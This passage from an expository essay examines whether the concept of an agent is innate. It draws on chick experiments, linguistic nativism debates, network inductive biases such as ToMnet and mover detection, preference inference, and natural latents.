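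A preference broad enough to include cats still usually directs a chick to its mother, because she is usually the first animal it meets. Through imprinting, the chick then learns what she in particular looks like. Vallortigara and colleagues suggest that chicks have one system that directs their attention to the right class of things and another that learns the details.

*Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022) reviews other studies, which found that chicks prefer an object that starts moving by itself to one pushed by something else. Chicks also prefer objects that change speed to objects that move steadily, and two later studies replicated this result. They also prefer objects that point in the direction they are moving, as most animals do when they move.

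These preferences fall short of a concept of an agent. Lemaire, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion*, showed moving discs to 276 chicks with no visual experience, 46 in each of six experiments. In one display, which imitated a family of chickens, three small discs converged on a large one when it moved off. The researchers designed this display to appeal to chicks, but the chicks preferred displays in which one disc's movements did not predict when the others would move. They seem to have been drawn to unpredictable timing, and the study gives no evidence that they took the small discs to be trying to reach the large one. Lemaire and Vallortigara say it is still unknown whether chicks can detect a chase without experience.

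So the chicks provide good evidence for an unlearned bias in attention but little evidence about goals. The best evidence that chicks have unlearned expectations about what will happen next concerns objects.

Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised chicks from hatching in chambers where two walls were computer displays. In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a single virtual object that moved around an empty room, so they never saw one thing pass behind another. Then two panels rose from the virtual floor and the object went behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more of the next minute near the correct panel. Seven of the eight also passed a harder version, in which a panel slid over the object in the middle of the room and then moved back to the side with the object hidden behind it.

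The second experiment used eight new chicks. Four grew up in a normal world. The other four saw an object go behind one panel and reappear from behind the other thousands of times, and never saw a hidden object behave normally. The unnatural world was as regular as the normal one, so a chick that had learned its rule would have gone to the opposite panel in the test. All four chicks raised in the unnatural world went to the panel where the object had disappeared, as the normally raised chicks did.

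Object permanence is a clear case of something that a network can learn from video, as V-JEPA did, but that chicks do not learn by watching. The chicks had it with no relevant visual experience, and kept it when all their experience of hidden objects contradicted it. A network trained only to predict would very probably have learned the unnatural rule from the same experience.

Still, the result from the unnatural world comes from only four chicks. The researchers tested each chick in the second experiment about 1,700 times on average, so there is little doubt about what these four did, but four is a small sample. A simpler habit of going wherever the object was last visible would also explain the results of the second experiment. The results with the sliding panel in the first experiment are evidence against that explanation, but Wood and colleagues did not use the panel with the chicks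 from the unnatural world.

An empiricist can reply that the chicks learned before they hatched. Wood and colleagues, who include Spelke, take this possibility seriously. Long before an animal opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retinas. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Brains also strengthen connections between cells according to the timing of their activity. In simulations, networks that combine this learning rule with such waves develop biases useful for vision. If chicks get object permanence this way, they learn it from data that their own eyes produce.

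It would then be innate by Dupre's test, which counts a trait as innate to the extent that its structure does not come from the creature's dealings with the environment it perceives. But Dupre also requires nativists to show that a specialised system is responsible, and a learning rule found throughout the brain is not obviously specialised for anything.

Experience after hatching also matters. Chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place do worse on tests of object permanence. Before Vallortigara and colleagues tested their chicks, they put each one on a treadmill in the dark for half an hour, because earlier work had shown that such exercise is crucial for these preferences to develop. Since walking in the dark cannot show a chick what a hen looks like, the exercise seems to activate the preference without teaching it.

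The corresponding experiment on agents would raise chicks among shapes that always take pointless detours, then test whether the chicks still expect a shape to take the short route. Even a clear result might not apply to humans. Wood and colleagues leave open whether animals that mature more slowly and learn more flexibly resist contrary evidence as much as chicks do.

### The precedent of grammar

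Linguists have argued for years about innateness and neural networks, and their dispute is the best guide to how a similar dispute about agents would go. Chomsky's standard example is the English question. To turn "The man is tall" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who had heard only simple sentences might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is". Applied to "The man who is tall is in the room", that rule gives "Is the man who tall is in the room?", a mistake that, according to Dupre, children never make. They move the "is" of the main clause, so they must be following the sentence's structure and not just its word order. Chomsky claimed that someone could go through much of life without hearing a sentence that reveals the right rule, and he inferred that children expect from the start that rules depend on structure.

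For a long time both sides relied on intuition about what a child could learn. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) warned that these intuitions may be unreliable and proposed testing them with networks. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, also thought that networks might help establish which conclusions the evidence warrants. The answers depend on how the networks are trained. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe recurrent networks that in 2018 learned the wrong rule for forming questions. In 2025 another team trained models on the same sentences with a different objective, and these learned the right rule.

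Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that large language models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". The models make remarkably few grammatical errors, although nobody programmed them with grammar, and he concluded that they are the best theory of language we have.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two nativist claims that people tend to confuse: that no amount of linguistic data would be enough to learn grammar without innate knowledge, and that the data children actually get are not enough. Any language model that masters grammar is evidence against the first claim. But it is the second that bears on how children learn, and only a model trained on data like theirs can test it. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, while recent models train on tens of trillions of words and word fragments, very roughly a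 million times what a 5-year-old has heard. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers limit the training data to 10 or 100 million words. Dupre considers the results preliminary and encouraging to both sides.

Researchers have sometimes been too quick to treat evidence about what is learnable as evidence about how children learn. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) quotes several, including two who wrote that a network's success would show that exposure to language is "in principle" sufficient, "against the innatist hypothesis". But children could have innate grammatical knowledge even if exposure were sufficient in principle.

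Nativists replied first that the comparison is unfair. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023), in *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, endorse an earlier complaint by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and others that networks get far more training than any human. In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, which he presented in 2025, Bowers extends the complaint to models trained on a child's share of data, because their training conditions and learning resources still differ from a child's. He also cites three signs that networks lack biases that humans have:

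- Children who hear only a degraded language turn it into a well-structured one. Networks do not.
- Networks learn "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language has, about as easily as real ones.
- Humans find it harder to learn a language after a certain age. Networks do not.

Futrell and Mahowald dispute the point about impossible languages. In a 2024 study they co-authored, every impossible variant was harder for language models to learn than English. They add that humans may not be so selective, since people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian in a 2003 experiment.

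*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) confirms that language models stay flexible for longer than people do. The study concludes that experience alone need not produce the decline people show with age, but that this is only weak evidence that an innate mechanism does. This caution is sensible, because people and networks differ in many other ways that could explain why only people decline.

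Futrell and Mahowald draw a much milder conclusion than Piantadosi. They write that language models are an argument against the view that the biases needed for language must be specific to language and must rule some grammars out completely, but not against innate biases themselves. A learner might have only a mild preference for some kinds of grammar, and that preference might come from an innate bias as general as a tendency to relate words that are close together.

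As Dupre observes, this compromise creates some tension for empiricists. To show that networks learn language in a humanlike way, they want networks to learn human languages more easily than impossible ones. But they also need those networks to have no language-specific biases, or the results won't refute nativism. They can have both only if the preference for human languages comes from something more general.

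Empiricists about agents would face the same problem. The chicks in the unnatural world were given the equivalent of an impossible language, and they failed to learn it. Liu and Spelke's 6-month-olds had a much milder version of this treatment. They watched a ball jump for no reason and still expected it to move efficiently afterwards. Researchers could train a network on video in which everything takes the longest way round. If the network learned to expect detours as readily as short routes, it would lack a bias that babies may have, and its success with ordinary video would be weaker evidence of how babies learn. If it learned detours less readily, empiricists would have to explain where that difficulty came from.

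### What the main positions can accept

Buckner's empiricism allows for much unlearned structure. Hume held that our simple ideas first come from sensory impressions, which critics often take to mean that ideas are mere copies. Buckner proposes instead that simple concepts first arise when the mind transforms sensory impressions in systematic ways that are not tied to any one subject. On this view, babies can be born with memory, attention and imagination, as long as these do not come with ready-made ideas. Buckner's list of faculties also includes empathy, and a nativist could fairly object that a faculty for sharing others' feelings has few uses apart from dealing with agents.

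Buckner also accepts that showing something to be learnable explains only how people could acquire it. He argues that a network can show how they actually do only if it shares the relevant mechanism with the brain, described at a suitable level of abstraction. This is the right requirement, but meeting it takes a theory of how features of the network correspond to features of the mind, and Buckner acknowledges that such theories are still largely missing.

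In a 2015 passage that Buckner quotes, Margolis and Laurence, who call their side rationalism, list subjects for which the mind might have special-purpose systems, including agency, goals, tools, predators, kinship and number. Rationalists can agree that babies learn a lot about agents by watching people, and that a network could learn as much from video. They would still expect babies to learn with the help of something built for the purpose, like the chicks' attraction to moving animals.

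Marcus (2022), in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, thinks it is a mistake to oppose innateness to learning. An animal that falls ill soon after tasting something will avoid that taste for a long time. It learns to do this through a mechanism that evolved for that one kind of learning. Marcus also points out that a chimpanzee raised among humans does not develop a human mind. Its surroundings are much the same as a human child's, so the difference must lie mainly in the learner. This is a good argument that humans have special equipment for learning, but it does not show that any of that equipment is specific to learning about agents.

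Marcus adds that anyone who believes in learning is already a nativist, since at least one learning mechanism must be innate. In this broad sense, Buckner is a nativist too. By this definition, no network could be evidence against nativism, because every network starts with a learning algorithm it did not learn. People would still have the same dispute about agents, but they would need another name for it.

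In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) raise a different objection, that Spelke treats core knowledge as simply the innate product of evolution and so never explains how it develops in each child. On their view, whether knowledge is innate is the wrong question. For example, it is reasonable to call the chicks' preference for biological motion "innate", but that word would not have led anyone to guess that the preference depends on exercise in the dark. A nativist can answer that we may know a trait does not come from an animal's surroundings well before we know how it develops. Both points seem right, and the objection is a good reason to keep investigating a trait after calling it innate.

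Machine learning could help with that investigation. Wood and colleagues suggest training networks in two stages, first on imitations of the waves that cross the retina before birth and then on the visible world. If a network trained only on the first stage expected hidden objects to persist, it would have learned this with a general learning rule from data that no object had produced. It is harder to see what could prepare a network or a baby for agents in the same way, because the waves move continuously, as objects do, but not toward goals.

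## Built-in biases of networks as stand-ins for innate knowledge

A network's success counts against nativism only if the network began with no more help than a baby has, and networks always begin with some help. Suppose a learner has watched the shape make its eight trips to the ball on the left, and must now predict three new scenes in which the ball is on the right. In each scene the shape either follows the ball or goes left, so the three scenes can turn out in 2³ = 8 ways. Any prediction about a given scene is right in four of the eight. A learner that gave all eight the same weight would therefore do no better than a coin toss, however many trips it had watched. It can do better only if it favours some outcomes in advance and the shape's behaviour fits that preference. Mathematicians have proved more general versions of this result, known as "no free lunch" theorems.

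Every network therefore has biases, and the useful thing to ask is whether any of them concern agents.

### Where the biases sit

The easiest bias to see is in the architecture, the way a network's parts connect. The best example for agents is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, designed to predict the behaviour of simple artificial agents moving around a grid. It has three parts. A "character net" turns each past episode of one agent's behaviour into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds the lists together:

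character = f(episode 1) + f(episode 2) + … + f(episode N),

where f is a function that the network learns. A "mental state net" takes the character and whatever the agent has done so far in the current episode, and produces a second embedding. A "prediction net" combines both with the present scene to predict the agent's next move, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will visit.

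The designers built a good deal of structure into the input. The episodes are already grouped by agent, so the network never has to work out that it is watching the same individual again. Each scene is also split into layers, with one for the walls, one for each object and one for the agent's position. A baby has to sort all this out for itself. *ToMCAT* (2025) still uses this design, giving each member of a team a character embedding of the same kind.

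The training objective, the quantity that training minimises, can also favour agents or neglect them. ToMnet's objective includes predicting whether the agent will take each object, which directs the network towards objects as possible goals. An objective based on pixels tends to neglect agents. If a shape covers 1 per cent of the screen, a network can get 99 per cent of the pixels right without predicting where the shape will go. V-JEPA avoids this problem because it does not predict pixels. But the objective may matter less than these examples suggest, since Rabinowitz and colleagues found that ToMnet's embeddings sorted agents by favourite object even when the network had to predict only the next move.

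Babies also get their data in a certain order, whereas engineers usually shuffle a network's data. *Why are you looking at me?* describes a study by Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith in which babies looked mostly at faces at first, and increasingly at hands over their first two years. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* reports a similar trend between 3 and 30 months, with older children looking more at hands when people in a video did something complicated with them.

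Engineers also add pretrained parts. A system for studying gaze, for example, may include a face detector trained on pictures in which people had marked the faces. The system as a whole then starts with a concept that people gave it.

Finally, earlier training can leave a network with a prior. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained some copies of ToMnet on agents that nearly always made the same move, and others on agents that moved erratically. Suppose a new agent moves left once. With five possible moves, an ideal Bayesian observer expects it to move left again with probability

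(1 + α) / (1 + 5α),

where α is small for a population of consistent agents and large for a population of erratic ones. For the consistent agents (α = 0.01) this is 96 per cent, and for the erratic ones (α = 3) it is 25 per cent. Each copy's predictions came close to the ideal for the population it had trained on. Both copies saw the same single move, and drew different conclusions because of what they had met before.

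### A test for innate-like biases

Few of these biases resemble an innate concept of an agent. To resemble one, a bias must meet three conditions. It must be specific to agents, rather than equally helpful with falling stones. It must carry some content about agents, so that some behaviour would be unexpected. And the network must lose the capacity when researchers remove the bias. Removal alone proves little, because the capacity also depends on things that have nothing to do with agents, such as electrical power.

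Two of the biases below, convolution and attention, are common in modern networks. Convolution applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, so a network that can recognise a ball on the left can also recognise it on the right. Attention lets a network process each part of the input using whichever other parts help with the prediction. Another of the biases, a built-in planner, is the inverse-planning model described earlier.

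| Bias | Specific to agents? | Content about agents? | Does removing it remove the capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | No | No | No. Other designs learn to see, usually from more data |
| Attention | No | No | No. Older designs without it learn many of the same things |
| ToMnet's character embedding | As used, yes, though the same wiring could summarise anything seen repeatedly | A little: individuals have lasting dispositions | In part |
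| Built-in planner | Yes | Yes: agents have goals and take cheap routes | Yes, unless the rest of the system can learn to plan |

Only the planner passes outright. Convolution fails, but it could still help with the swapped-objects test, because the rule "goes to the ball" may be easier to learn for a network that represents the ball the same way wherever it is. That would be the kind of case empiricists need, in which a general bias favours the right answer about agents.

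ToMnet's embedding falls in between, because it builds in the assumption that individuals have stable characters but not that they have goals. In the experiment with consistent and erratic agents, no agent had a goal, yet ToMnet learned to predict them. It learned about goals only when Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on agents that sought out objects. After that, it predicted that even an agent it had never seen before would take the only object within reach.

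Training minimised the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the agent's actual move. Taking the logarithms to be natural, we can convert the results for new agents in the tests that removed parts of the network into average probabilities (strictly, geometric means). Guessing blindly among five moves would give 20 per cent.

| Version of ToMnet | Loss | Average probability of the actual move |
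|---|---|---|
| Neither character net nor mental state net | 1.12 | 33% |
| Mental state net only | 0.98 | 38% |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 42% |
| Both | 0.73 | 48% |
| Both, but with characters swapped among agents | 1.69 | 18% |

The network relies on information about which character is which, since it does worse than blind guessing when given the wrong character. But past episodes reach the rest of the network only through the character net, so removing it takes away both the evidence from those episodes and the division into individuals. A fairer test would supply the same episodes in one stream, not sorted by character.

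ToMnet also learned that an agent will act on an outdated belief if the objects change places out of its sight, even in a version trained without such changes. Rabinowitz and colleagues do not attribute this to the architecture, and they are right that nothing in the architecture concerns beliefs. But the input still marked which thing in the scene might have beliefs.

### Hands and gaze from a simple cue

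Some biases contain almost nothing about agents but lead a learner to them. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, asked how babies learn to recognise hands, which are small, keep changing shape and seldom stand out in a scene. They wrote a program that divides a video into small square cells and looks for what they call a "mover" event:

1. A cell looks the same for at least two seconds.
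2. Motion enters the cell and leaves again within a second.
3. The cell is still for another two seconds.
4. It now looks different from before.

A hand has this effect when it takes a cup off a table. A rolling ball may also have it when it knocks something over, but hands have it far more often. The program does not need to recognise the hand or the cup, because it only compares patches of the image over time.

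It then cuts out the area around each event and treats these patches as examples of a single kind of thing. About 65 per cent of the patches contained hands, compared with 17 per cent when the researchers selected patches by any sort of motion. The figure was under 2 per cent for three other methods, which picked out eye-catching regions, regions likely to contain an object, and features typical of people.

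A detector trained on the mover patches was right 97 per cent of the time when it reported a hand, but it found only 2 per cent of the hands, mostly ones in the act of grasping. The program improved by following each hand for a couple of seconds and by learning where hands are in relation to the face and shoulders. It learned new postures from hands it recognised by appearance, and then used familiar postures to find and learn from hands that looked different. After three rounds it was almost as good as a version trained on hands marked by people.

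The program also learned about gaze from mover events. People tend to look at a thing just before they touch it. At the start of each event, the program took a picture of the person's face and paired it with the direction from the face to the event. From these pairs, it learned to judge where new people were looking, nearly as accurately as two adults who saw the same pictures.

The researchers also trained a detector on video of a person's own hands, filmed from near the head. It did badly on other people's hands at work, with a precision below 5 per cent. This is some evidence against the idea that babies learn to recognise hands by watching their own. It has less bearing on Woodward's proposal that babies learn from their own actions what hands are for.

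Mover detection gets a mixed result on the three-part test. The program failed to learn about hands without it. But mover detection contains no information about goals, and it is specific to agents only because agents happen to cause most mover events. A nativist can point out that the learner needed a special-purpose cue, while an empiricist can reply that the cue contains no concept of a hand, let alone of an agent. Ullman and colleagues conclude that a complex concept may be "neither learned on its own nor innate". They add that babies might learn the sensitivity to movers itself, very early, from something simpler.

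The study was limited by its training material, about an hour of video that largely showed actors moving things on tables, and by its use of a ready-made face detector. The rival methods date from 2012 or earlier. A modern network might well learn to find hands without any built-in cue, in which case removing the cue would reduce performance much less.

A study of infants provides some independent support. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* tested a prediction from a robot that had learned to follow gaze, and found that babies followed horizontal and vertical shifts of gaze with different accuracy. Theories that babies follow gaze because they understand shared attention don't predict this difference. The paper concludes that a simple learning mechanism may be enough to explain gaze following if its input has the right structure.

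### A category without a meaning

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, gave a network the category of animate things but no information about them. In their version of Woodward's test, animate actors, such as a girl, follow the object after the swap, while inanimate ones, such as a suitcase, return to the same place. Two networks had to predict where the actor would go next. They were identical except that one received a marker with each actor, "animate" or "non-animate". Treger and Ullman got similar results when they replaced all the words with strings of 0s and 1s, so the words' ordinary meanings did not explain the difference between the two networks.

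After 320 examples, the network with the marker was always right, and the network without it was right about 80 per cent of the time. With four times as many examples, the network without the marker reached only 87 per cent. In a harder task with actors that neither network had seen before, the network with the marker scored 100 per cent and the other scored 65 per cent.

The hard part of the task was working out which of two rules to apply, and the marker indicated this to the network, so some advantage is unsurprising. The result is still useful for thinking about innateness because the marker is specific to agents but has no content, and the network learned what animate things do from examples. A baby could in principle be born with such a category and have to learn everything about its members.

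A simple cue can take the place of the marker. In another experiment, Treger and Ullman added two opening frames in which animate actors moved by themselves and inanimate ones stayed put. One network first learned to sort actors by this cue, then used the result to make predictions, which were soon nearly perfect. A network that received all the frames at once reached about 60 per cent with the smallest set of examples and 85 per cent with the largest. However, the researchers chose the cue and labelled the actors as animate or inanimate while the first network learned to sort them, work that evolution would have to do for a baby.

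A learner that has a category may not use it. Treger and Ullman also tested eight large models that take both images and text, an older and a newer one from each of four families. On average, the models identified which actors were animate 98 per cent of the time. But five of the eight chose the usual object in at most 53 per cent of trials when predicting what an animate actor would do after the swap. Adults chose it in 75 per cent of trials, and the two best models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, in 84 and 85 per cent. The weaker models could label actors as animate but did not apply what the label implies, so a test for innate-like biases has to check what a learner infers from a category.

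### Knowledge in the starting weights

ToMnet picked up its prior as a by-product of training. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) set out to give a network a chosen prior. They studied language, but the method would work for any subject in which someone can write the prior down.

They began with a Bayesian model that gives high prior probability to artificial languages with short definitions, such as the language whose sentences are AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They drew many languages from this prior. For each one, they copied a network, trained the copy on some of the language's sentences and tested it on others. Then they adjusted the original network so that a fresh copy would learn that language better. By the end, the original network's weights let it learn almost any simple language quickly.

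On 56 languages that were new to it, this network needed about as few examples as the Bayesian model, while a standard network needed around ten times as many. The advantage nearly disappeared when both networks were trained on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, although the network with the instilled bias was better at long chains of phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

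The two networks had the same architecture and learned each new language by the same procedure, so both would look like general-purpose learners from their designs alone. They differed only in their starting weights. To claim that a network learned about agents with nothing built in, one therefore has to examine where its starting weights came from as well as its architecture.

The network acquired this bias from thousands of earlier languages but already had it before training on a new one, so whether the bias counts as learned depends on whether we include that earlier training. The earlier training is similar to evolution, and learning the new language is similar to learning within one person's life, though McCoy and Griffiths do not claim that people got their biases this way. They suggest comparing theories by using the method to give networks different candidate biases, training them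 all on what children hear, and seeing which learns most like a child. Researchers could do the same for the concept of an agent by giving one network the assumption that agents are efficient and another only a preference for short descriptions, then training both on video from cameras worn by babies.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that the method does not instil a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data for as long as it learns, whereas McCoy and Griffiths' network only starts from good initial weights, and nothing keeps it near them as it trains. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on small samples of each language for at most 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55 passes, it began to memorise its examples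 and got worse at predicting new sentences. They also tested it on a language in which every string is a run of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the network correctly predicted where a string should end only up to 38 As, while the Bayesian model is right at any length.

If a network's built-in knowledge wears off with further training, that is a serious objection to using the network as a stand-in for an animal with innate knowledge. The chicks in Wood and colleagues' experiments kept expecting hidden objects to stay where they were, even after thousands of events that suggested otherwise.

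### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

So far this section has considered which biases help a learner predict agents. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that inferring what agents want requires a further assumption, which a learner cannot get from watching them, however long it watches.

They describe an agent with a reward function R, which specifies how much the agent values each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). If the shape always goes to the ball and never to the cube, at least three descriptions fit its behaviour.

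| Description | Value of ball | Value of cube | How the shape chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants the ball | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value |
| Anti-rational, wants to avoid the ball | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows the fixed rule "go to the ball" |

The first two will agree in any situation. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

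(−p)(−R) = p(R),

and the behaviour is identical. Adding walls and detours does not help, because an anti-rational agent that values effort will take the shortest route. Nor does it help to see whether the agent smiles when it reaches the ball. Smiling is more behaviour, and the observer would have to assume that agents smile when they get what they want.

We can't find the right description here by preferring the simplest one, which is how scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program for the anti-rational description needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as short as the rational one. Descriptions in which the agent wants nothing, or wants only to do exactly what it is doing at each moment, are among the shortest. A sensible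 description of real people is probably much longer, because it has to specify all the ways they fail to get what they want.

Nobody can therefore learn preferences from behaviour without assuming something about how preferences lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about AI systems meant to work out what people want and help them get it. A system that settled on −R would act to bring about whatever its users most wanted to avoid. The result also applies to human observers. People routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

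Several things limit this apparent argument for nativism. The first two descriptions make the same predictions, so a baby or a network does not have to choose between them to pass a looking-time test. The proof also assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, which is what a baby has to find out. A goal predicts what the shape will do in a new scene, while a list of what it did in past scenes does not. This gives a learner with limited data a reason to prefer goals to lists, but no reason to prefer R to −R.

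The simplicity result is also not fully rigorous. A program's length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. Their claim that sensible descriptions of people are more complex is an informal conjecture.

The missing assumption may also be as modest as "agents mostly do what serves their goals", which would rule out the anti-rational shape. A baby might learn this from its own case, since it wants the toy and finds itself reaching for it. Rabinowitz and colleagues similarly suggest that people's access to some of their own mental states might help them learn about other people's. The baby would still have to assume that others are like itself. So it needs more than watching others, but the addition could be either an innate assumption about agents or a general habit of reasoning from familiar cases to new ones.

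### What genes can point to

Genes would have to supply any innate assumption about agents, and there is an argument that they could not do so in any detail. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants a network to value trees. The engineer expects the network to learn the concept of a tree, but cannot know before training which connections will encode it, so cannot write code in advance that reads the concept from them. Likewise, if the brain learns concepts such as death or a person's own family, their location depends on experience, so the genome has no fixed place to attach a fear or a desire to.

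In people blind from birth, the parts of the brain that usually handle vision take on other work. A circuit that relied on the concept of a person being where sighted people have it would probably fail in them, yet they care about others as much as anyone does.

The genome can specify where sensory input enters the brain, so it could encode a circuit near the eye that responds to a simple pattern and connects to attention or reward. Turner therefore thinks that mostly simple cues and general learning machinery are innate, and that the rest develops from them.

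Critics have made three main replies. First, the genome could identify a concept by example. It might encode a few crude templates and, once the brain has developed, attach a response to whichever cells react to them most strongly. Second, an innate circuit could identify the concept until a learned one takes over, as seems to happen in imprinting. Third, bodies had systems for regulating hunger and responding to danger long before they had large brains, and evolution could tie learned concepts to those systems. Turner accepts that such schemes are possible but thinks they explain little of human psychology.

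The second reply is close to Turner's own conclusion, because the innate part is again a crude cue. Turner's argument shows that genes would have trouble locating a concept that the brain learns, but Spelke holds that babies do not learn the basic concept of an agent. If genes build the system that represents agents, they can also determine where it goes and what it connects to. Turner's argument counts against her view only if that part of the brain starts out without any such structure, which is the point in dispute.

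There is good evidence for cues of the kind Turner describes. Chicks approach anything that moves like an animal, and very young babies prefer dots arranged like a face to the same dots upside down, although psychologists still debate whether that preference is innate. Mover detection would be another such cue, and Ullman and colleagues predict from it that babies who often see a mechanical device move objects should come to expect of it what they expect of hands. A nativist might predict the same for any device that moves by itself, so a better test would use a device that something else visibly pushes. Such a device would still produce mover events but would give no sign of being an agent.

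## What it would take for "agent" to be a natural abstraction

Knowing whether babies learn the concept of an agent or start with it would not settle whether other kinds of learners arrive at the same concept. Wentworth and Lorell give a precise condition under which one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's. A single agent's goal can meet this condition fairly well, but it is much less clear that the general category "agent" does.

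### Natural latents

A latent variable is something a learner does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Take two observations, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ.

- Λ mediates if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Once a learner knows Λ, seeing X₁ tells it nothing more about X₂.
- Λ is redundant if a learner can work it out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A natural latent is a variable that can be estimated from either of two observations and that accounts for everything they have in common. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. Anyone can estimate it from one small region, and the detailed motions of the molecules in two distant regions have nothing in common beyond that temperature. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The heights of two brothers, for example, are correlated because the brothers share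 genes and meals, but nobody can work out those shared causes from one brother's height.

The main theorem is that any variable that mediates determines any variable that is redundant. The exact case takes only a few lines. Suppose that Λ mediates and that Λ′ is redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Fix a value λ of Λ, pick any value v that Λ′ might take, and let q be the probability that Λ′ = v given that Λ = λ. Then

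q = P(f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v | λ)
= P(f₁(X₁) = v | λ) × P(f₂(X₂) = v | λ)
= q × q.

The first line holds because both functions always give Λ′, and the second because Λ mediates. The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1, so knowing Λ leaves no uncertainty about Λ′.

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same world. They may explain it with different latent variables, but both latents mediate. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediating latent Bob uses determines it. If both are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice can be sure of recovering her latent from Bob's only if hers is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂, because each trivially mediates, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each observation alone, as redundancy requires.

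The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them. This is a strong assumption when one learner is a baby and the other a network. The networks that Stojnić and colleagues tested did not share the babies' expectations, so the theorem does not apply to them. Where it does apply, it shows only that learners who already make the same predictions can translate the concepts behind them.

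The theorem also doesn't show that Bob uses Alice's concept. A learner that stores every detail of X₁ has enough information to work out the concept, but may never do so. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that learners will often use natural latents anyway. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which suits a learner that can pass only a little information from one stage of its processing to the next. It is also the largest redundant variable, which suits a learner that must not depend too heavily on any one observation.

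### A goal as a natural latent

Suppose an agent wants either a ball or a cube, with equal probability, and makes one journey in each of two mazes. If nothing but the goal connects the journeys, they are independent given the goal, so the goal mediates between them. The goal is also roughly redundant, because an observer can usually tell from either journey which object the agent wanted.

Say that each journey reveals the goal with 95 per cent reliability. Before seeing a journey, the observer is uncertain by one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Afterwards the uncertainty is

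−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

The theorem still holds approximately, but the errors add up. If mediation is exact, another learner's mediating variable may leave up to twice the uncertainty about the goal that remains after one observation, or 0.57 bits, which is a poor guarantee when the goal contains only one bit. If each of the two observations consists of three such journeys instead of one, the uncertainty after either falls to about 0.04 bits, and the bound to 0.09. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same kind of grouping for rolls of a biased die, with the first 500 rolls as one observation and the second 500 as the other, instead of single rolls.

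Real agents bring more than a goal to each maze. If this agent has a limp, it will be slow in both mazes, so the journeys will no longer be independent given its goal alone. The latent variable then has to include the limp, along with any other lasting habits and abilities. Two learners would therefore share a representation of something like the agent's whole character, but the theorem does not guarantee that they would divide it into goals and everything else in the same way.

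They might even describe the goal differently. One might use Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational description, in which the agent wants to avoid the ball. Anyone who knew one description could work out the other, so the two are the same latent under the theorem.

The assumption that the learners divide up their observations in the same way is also a strong one here. To treat two journeys as X₁ and X₂, a learner must already have picked out one individual and recognised it in a new maze. ToMnet's designers did this for it, but being able to do it may be a large part of having the concept of an agent.

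### From one goal to the category

Finding a natural latent for this agent's goal is not enough to establish the category "agent", because many things that nobody would call agents also have natural latents, with the same mathematics as for the ball and the cube. A magnet's strength explains how it pulls two different piles of nails, and an observer can infer it from either pile. A thermostat's setting likewise explains its behaviour on two cold days. Measurements at two distant bends of a river may be roughly independent given how much water the river is carrying, and an observer can estimate that amount at either bend.

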